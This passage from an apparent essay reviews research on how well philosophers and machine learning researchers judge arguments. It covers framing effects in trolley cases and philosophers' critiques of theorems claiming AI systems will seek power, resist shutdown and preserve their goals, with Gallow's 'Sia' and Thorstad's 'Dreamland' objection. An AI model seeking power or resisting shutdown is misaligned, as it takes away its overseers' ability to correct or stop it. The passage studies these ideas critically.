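Each argument would appear in three forms: alone, with an irrelevant technical sentence, and with an equally long sentence about something ordinary, such as the layout of the warehouse. The technical sentence might be that the system's network multiplies matrices and that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, set its parameters. That would be true whether the system resisted or accepted shutdown. The technical sentence should come last and make no causal claim, to avoid the wording problems in the 2008 neuroscience experiment. The ordinary sentence would show whether readers were responding to the technical content or just to length, which matters because padding alone raised machine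 learning researchers' ratings of peer reviews.

Before the experiment, a panel of philosophers and machine learning researchers would check that each reason supports its conclusion and that the added sentences don't. The panel wouldn't have to agree about what real systems will do. Participants would rate how well each argument supports its conclusion and, separately, how likely they think the conclusion is to be true. They would state their general views on AI risk, their employer and their source of funding only at the end, so that these questions couldn't influence the ratings.

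Physicists would be a useful comparison group because they have similar mathematical training but usually less experience with neural networks. The technical sentence should raise machine learning researchers' ratings less than physicists' if knowing the vocabulary protects readers, and more if familiar terms give readers unearned confidence. Another version with irrelevant neuroscience would test whether machine learning researchers resist detail from their own field better than detail from another field.

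The experiment would have to be large. As with the neuroscientists, an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.25 standard deviations requires about 250 readers per condition. Detecting a difference of that size between the two groups' effects requires about 500 per condition in each group, or 2,000 people just to compare the plain and technical forms. If each person instead rated several arguments, some plain and some technical, and readers' average ratings of the two forms had a correlation of 0.5, about 250 people in each group would be enough, although some might guess the purpose. Grace and colleagues got replies from 15% of the AI researchers they contacted, so recruiting 250 would take about 1,700 invitations.

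## How philosophers judge philosophical and technical arguments

Few philosophers can check a claim about how neural networks learn, but all of them have spent years learning to tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Philosophers have debated for some time how much this training protects them, but mostly in relation to simpler material than alignment arguments.

The debate about philosophers' expertise began with imagined cases. Philosophers often test a theory by describing a situation, asking whether someone in it knows something or acts wrongly, and treating their intuition (the answer that comes to mind without explicit reasoning) as evidence. Experimental philosophers gave members of the public such cases and found that irrelevant details, such as the order of the cases, changed their answers. The "expertise defence" is the reply that these findings don't apply to philosophers,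 because training makes their judgements less open to irrelevant influences.

Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot (2021), in *Philosophers’ linguistic expertise*, point out that philosophers might have more practice with imagined cases, know more about a subject such as ethics, or be better at working out what words mean in context. Defenders of philosophers' expertise also draw comparisons with other professions. Timothy Williamson notes that we reasonably assume physicists think better about physics than laypeople do, without waiting for an experiment to confirm it.

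### Whether philosophers get the right practice

Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) reply in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?* that people are bad at guessing which kinds of training produce expertise. They considered whether philosophers might gain better concepts, knowledge of established theories or skill with hypothetical cases, and found no good reason to think any of these would protect philosophers.

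Their main worry is that philosophers don't get enough feedback on their judgments. Chess players, weather forecasters and livestock judges become reliable because they see many cases and soon learn whether they were right, much as Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trustworthy intuition require. The philosopher Steve Clarke gives the example of a nurse who suspects that a patient is about to have a heart attack. She will soon find out whether she was right, but a philosopher with an intuition about what knowledge is can't look up the answer.

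Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status…*, answers that this evidence comes from the wrong kinds of task. It mostly concerns people who predict events, intervene in them or sort things into fixed categories. Someone who analyses the concept of knowledge does none of these, so we shouldn't expect her to learn of her mistakes from what happens next, as a nurse can. Bach suggests that philosophers can instead learn from whether their theories are coherent, simple and able to unify what we know.

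Much of the research also compared experts with statistical formulas, not with novices. In Pennsylvania, a three-variable formula was better at predicting which prisoners would reoffend than a four-stage process run by parole officials. That doesn't show that novices would have matched the officials. Bach cites professional stock pickers who did worse than statistical models but better than novices.

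The point about formulas weakens the case that philosophers are no better than beginners. The suggestion about coherence and simplicity is less reassuring, because a false theory can have both qualities, and both help make a bad explanation satisfying.

But Bach also counts mathematics and other formal systems among the fields with direct feedback, and logic seems to belong with them. If a student wrongly thinks a conclusion follows, her teacher can give her an example in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The feedback argument therefore gives some reason to expect philosophers to be good at checking inferences, even if their intuitions about cases are no better than anyone else's.

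Egler and Ross (2018), in *Philosophical expertise under the microscope*, argue for judging expertise case by case in this way, because different intuitions come from different mental processes, each with its own biases. Judgements about whether somebody knows something are open to the curse of knowledge, the subject of the best-known neuroscience item. Reluctance to kill one person to save several seems to come from an emotional response. Training that corrects one of these may not affect the other.

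### The order and wording of moral cases

The largest test of the expertise defence covered here, *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), concerns moral judgement. It compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Nearly all the philosophers had doctorates, as did 87% of the others, so level of education can't explain much of any difference between the groups.

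Every participant judged two versions of the "trolley problem", a puzzle about killing one person to save five. One was Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which someone pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

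People rated the Switch case 3.2 on average when they saw it first and 4.2 when they saw it after a case that most people find worse. The order therefore also affected whether they treated the two actions as morally equivalent.

| Group | Same rating for both actions, Switch first | Same rating for both actions, Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who saw Push | 24% | 45% |
| Everyone who saw Drop | 46% | 70% |
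| Philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |
| All other philosophers | 42% | 52% |

The order affected the ethicists at least as much as it affected other philosophers. Their larger shift could be due to chance, because only 99 of them gave usable answers. There was weak evidence that philosophers as a whole were less affected than other academics, but that difference could also be due to chance.

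The order of the cases affected participants just as much when they were told to reflect. Half of them had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They spent a median of 98 seconds on the first case, compared with 49 for the other half.

Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people. One response would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% chose the gamble when the text gave the number who would die, but only 32% did when it gave the number who would be saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Even philosophers who claimed expertise on this effect and a settled view about it chose the gamble far more often with the "die" wording (24 of 28) than with the "saved"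 wording (8 of 19).

One possible defence of these choices is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe option better than it looks. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should also have affected a second, similar problem with the opposite wording, where the share choosing the gamble hardly differed between the two groups (60% for "die" and 56% for "saved"). But that share had fallen from about 80% to 56% in the group that went from "die" to "saved", and had risen from about 40% to 60% in the group that went the other way. The wording apparently still mattered the second time, so this reply doesn't rule out the defence, though the defence can't explain the trolley results.

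Skill with principles may also spread an irrelevant influence from judgements about cases to the principles themselves. Among philosophers who had seen Drop, 32% said that harming someone face to face was morally better than doing it impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had seen Push. For other academics, the figures were 30% and 25%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. Philosophers may try harder to make their principles fit their judgements, which is usually sensible but not when an experimenter has just influenced those judgements. The evidence is mixed, however. In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers endorsed the principle that killing as a means is worse than killing as a side effect (62% against 46%), but the 2015 study didn't reproduce this.

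Fischer and colleagues reviewed eight studies, including these two, that compared philosophers with laypeople on ethically relevant cases. Irrelevant factors or biases influenced the philosophers in all eight. This counts against the expertise defence as a claim about moral intuitions, but it doesn't show that philosophers have no expertise. Bach points out that chess masters who have just solved several problems in one way often miss a better solution to the next, yet they are still far better at chess than novices. None of the eight studies tested how people judge arguments.

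### Puzzles with a checkable answer

The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of puzzles, like the bat-and-ball problem, where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In *Philosophical Temperament* (2010), Livengood and colleagues studied more than 4,000 people and found that philosophers scored higher on the test than people with the same level of education. Byrd (2014), in *Intuitive and Reflective Responses in Philosophy*, recruited more than 500 people through a philosophy blog and also found that those with philosophical training made fewer of these errors. They still made some, and how often they did was related to their views on various philosophical questions.

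Neither study shows that philosophy made people more reflective, because reflective students may be likelier to choose it.

Fischer and colleagues looked at something closer to reading. When people see a word, they automatically infer things that usually go with it, and then have to drop the inferences that don't fit the context. "See" usually implies that the object is in front of the viewer, for example. The researchers asked 92 psychology undergraduates and 94 philosophers with doctorates, 22 of them specialists in perception, to rate the plausibility of sentences from 1 to 5. The important ones put the object behind the person:

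- Chuck is aware of the spot on the wall behind him.
- Jack is aware of the problems that lie behind him.
- Jack sees the problems that lie behind him.

Both sentences about Jack can mean that he knows what problems he had in the past. To accept them, a reader has to drop the idea that Jack is looking at something in front of him.

The philosophers found the sentence about Chuck more plausible than the students did, which suggests that they were better at dropping the inference. Their advantage was smaller and not statistically significant with "aware of" and abstract objects such as problems, and they had no advantage with "see" and abstract objects. Both groups rated the "see" sentences less plausible than the same sentences with "aware of", by 0.40 standard deviations among the students and about 0.7 among the philosophers. The gap was wider for the philosophers because they rated "aware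 of" higher, not because they rated "see" lower.

In a large sample of ordinary British English, 71% of uses of "see" concerned perception, compared with only 21% of uses of "aware of". Fischer and colleagues think that when a word has a strongly dominant meaning, some of that meaning's associations stay active even when the reader knows that the writer means something else. Being generally better at dropping irrelevant inferences isn't enough to overcome this.

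The same idea helps to explain why philosophers can do well on the reflection test and no better than students on "see". Someone who answers ten cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle can add up the prices and find that they come to $1.20. A reader who finds a sentence about Jack slightly odd has no sum to check, and may not realise that she has made an inference. Reflection helps people reject an answer they have reason to suspect, but it can't help much with an influence they don't notice. (This is only one way to reconcile the results, because nobody gave the same philosophers both tasks.)

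A simpler explanation is that philosophers and students agree that "Jack sees the problems that lie behind him" is clumsy English. Earlier experiments that tracked students' pupils and reading times support the researchers' account but didn't include philosophers. The students in this experiment were also about 24 years younger than the philosophers on average. Fischer and colleagues found no sign that age explained the results, but without a group of other academics they can't separate the effects of philosophical training from those of general education.

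If the bias is real, it could affect serious arguments. Fischer and colleagues give the example of Macbeth, who "sees" a dagger that isn't there. Some philosophers have reasoned that since there was no physical dagger in front of him, there must have been a non-physical one. That follows only if "seeing" a dagger implies that some dagger is in front of you, and it doesn't imply that when the word describes a hallucination. A philosopher who reads that an AI system "seeks reward" might similarly draw inferences from the everyday meaning of "seeks", even after reading the technical definition, though no experiment here has tested that.

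### Valid arguments with false premises

Technical arguments set a reader two tasks. She has to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and whether the premises are true. Take this argument against testing language models for safety before their release:

1. A language model's parameters change whenever a user corrects it.
2. If a model's parameters change after a safety test, the test no longer describes the model.
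3. Users will correct this model after its safety test.
4. Therefore the safety test will soon no longer describe this model.

The conclusion follows, so the argument passes the first check. But the first premise is false for language models as companies normally run them. A correction becomes part of the text that the model works from, and the parameters stay the same until the developer trains the model again. (The second premise is too strong as well, since a tiny change might make no difference.)

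A philosopher could approve the reasoning without making any mistake in logic. Her training should help her see that the argument depends on the premise about corrections, and know what to ask an engineer. But she will ask only if she doubts that premise, and it sounds like common knowledge about software that "learns". A machine learning researcher would notice the error immediately, but might be slower to notice a gap between true premises and a conclusion, such as the step from "staying switched on would help the system" to "the system will try to stay switched on".

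No experiment on philosophers has yet separated spotting a faulty inference from spotting a false technical claim. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor included philosophers among the outsiders who judged scientific explanations, but the bad explanations in that study were bad because they were circular, not because they contained a false technical claim. A useful experiment would give philosophers and machine learning researchers the same arguments, some with a faulty inference and some with a false premise.

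### Trespassing and brittle skills

Ballantyne's warning about epistemic trespassers applies to philosophers who judge technical arguments. The obvious excuse for trespassers is that their skills carry over, and philosophers have a better claim to this excuse than most people because every field uses arguments.

Kilov (2020), in *The brittleness of expertise and why it matters*, thinks philosophers overrate how well expert skills transfer to other tasks. He calls expertise "brittle" because it often fails when the task changes slightly. Air traffic controllers, who keep track of many aircraft, were no better than other people at keeping track of shapes and colours. Skilled Tetris players were better than less skilled ones at mentally rotating Tetris pieces but not other shapes. Expert accountants were worse than novices at applying a new tax rule that replaced one they knew.

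Kilov argues that general rules of reasoning also depend on local knowledge. Almost any philosopher knows that a study of mathematics teaching needs a control group similar to the children who get the new lessons. But the two groups will always differ in some ways, such as parents' education or how often the children have played board games with numbers, and only someone who knows the research can say which differences matter. Philosophers may also remember the good questions they asked outside their speciality and forget the bad ones. Kilov suggests measuring how well they do by recording the questions at a sample of seminars and checking how many of the best came from non-specialists.

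The examples from other professions are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem. Many involve memory, perception or hand movements, and in some the experimenters changed the rules arbitrarily, as Kilov acknowledges. He also accepts that some skills, such as reading, work almost anywhere. Checking whether a conclusion follows may be more like reading than like playing Tetris. Philosophers' results on the Cognitive Reflection Test give this some support, because philosophical training doesn't involve problems like working out the price of a ball. But selection could also explain those results, if people who are already good at such problems are more likely to become philosophers.

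Kilov's argument about control groups is harder to answer because it concerns reasoning itself. It is also mostly about premises. The philosopher knows that the study's conclusion fails if the groups differ in a way that matters, but doesn't know whether they do.

Brittleness could even help the expertise defence, because researchers who test philosophers as one large group might miss expertise that is limited to narrow questions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman partly anticipated this by separately analysing philosophers who claimed both expertise and a stable opinion on the principle behind the trolley cases. The order of the cases changed the share who rated the two actions equally by 14 percentage points in this group, compared with 16 among the other philosophers. But the expert group had only 73 people, and their expertise was self-reported.

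Trespassing is also unavoidable for some questions. Ballantyne recognises that many questions belong to more than one field, and whether AI systems will seek power is one of them. A machine learning researcher trespasses when she decides what counts as a goal, as does a philosopher when she decides what training produces. If everyone kept to their own field, nobody could judge the whole argument. It makes more sense to ask which parts each reader can check and who should check the rest.

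### Philosophers on power-seeking theorems

Two philosophers have examined the mathematical case that AI systems will tend to seek power, and their work illustrates this division. Both begin by questioning, without mathematics, the step from saying that something would help an agent to saying that the agent may try to get it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom assumes this step in his standard statement of instrumental convergence. Gallow replies in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he isn't likely to try to become one because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. To know what an agent will pursue, we need to know its alternatives and the time and risks involved, as well as what would be useful to it.

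Gallow then uses decision theory to work out what we can say about an agent whose desires are completely unknown. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, draws her desires at random from all possible ones, and asks which choices would be rational for her. An option is favoured if Sia is more likely to choose it than she would be by chance, so with three options it needs a probability above one-third.

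Gallow finds that Sia would tend to favour options that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. An example simpler than his proofs shows how the preference for certainty can arise. Suppose Sia can choose either of two outcomes for certain, or a coin toss between two others, and that her desire for each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of two random numbers, which is rarely very high, so it is the best option only 29% of the time, while each certain outcome is best about 35% of the time.

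As the example suggests, these preferences can be slight. Gallow finds no general preference for survival, self-improvement or acquiring resources, and concludes that the results "at best weakly support" the claim that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. The preference for more choices resembles what Turner and colleagues proved. But Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as having power in the ordinary sense, and notes that it can have drawbacks, such as the time it takes to decide.

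Finding and interpreting these preferences took mathematics and philosophy, respectively, but little knowledge of machine learning, because Gallow granted the technical premises. He thinks it fair to ask whether an intelligent system must have desires at all, and whether training a system for a task makes it likely to want to do that task, but he sets both questions aside. In a discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow said that objections should focus on how he spread probabilities over Sia's desires. That is sensible, because engineers don't choose a system's training at random.

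Thorstad (2026) adds in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent that pursues power may still not pursue enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Most people want money, but few would rob a bank to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Anyone arguing for catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would take resources from others.

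Careful reading is enough to spot that gap, but Thorstad's best objection also requires understanding the theorem. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between shutdown and states A and B, and shutdown is best in only a third of the arrangements of rewards. If engineers replace the single shutdown state with a "Dreamland" of four harmless states, where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave, then four of the six states are in Dreamland, and so is the highest reward in two-thirds of the arrangements. By the same reasoning as before, the agent will usually choose to go there.

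Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. If counting arrangements predicts what agents will do, engineers can remove the danger by building a large enough Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, counting arrangements predicts its behaviour poorly, including how it responds to shutdown.

A defender could reply that the real world contains more possible states than engineers could ever put in Dreamland. But the number of states in the world depends on how finely the modeller divides it, and the theorem doesn't settle that. The Dreamland objection is strong, and it needed both skills, because thinking of it required following the mathematics, and checking the proof alone would have revealed no error.

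Thorstad is less convincing about how AI systems actually behave. He argues that language models understand morality well enough to avoid absurd readings of their goals. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused, for good moral reasons. But a model's answer to a question about an imaginary plan is weak evidence of what it would do as an agent after training had rewarded it for results. Thorstad also says that as systems become more capable and meet more varied situations, they become less likely to learn the wrong goal. That is an empirical claim about training, and his comparison with humans doesn't support it much.

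This is roughly what we would expect if philosophers' training protects them better against bad inferences than against bad technical premises. Turner's own objection, that trained networks don't generally aim at reward, fits this pattern because it depends on how training works. Thorstad mentions a related problem, that AI systems may not behave as if they were optimising goals, but chooses not to pursue it. So neither he nor Gallow overlooked the technical questions, but their strongest work is on other questions.

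Other philosophers have reached different conclusions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* gives the idea more support, finding that power, on several definitions, does help with a wide range of goals. But in many situations the options can't be clearly ranked by how much power they give, so the result doesn't help predict what an agent will do. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's version needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals, whereas Gallow found that a rational agent would at least lean towards preserving them. These claims aren't strictly incompatible, but they show that careful philosophers can emphasise very different things about the same thesis.

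Published critics are also a selected group. Philosophers who found the theorem convincing had less reason to write about it, and journals may have rejected critics who misunderstood it. The critics had help, too. Gallow wrote the 2023 draft on a philosophy fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and in the later version thanks the Center's director, the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* came out of a project whose members met in a reading group. These papers show that some philosophers can find real gaps in a technical argument, given enough time and the right colleagues, but they don't show how often a philosopher reading the same theorem alone would find them.
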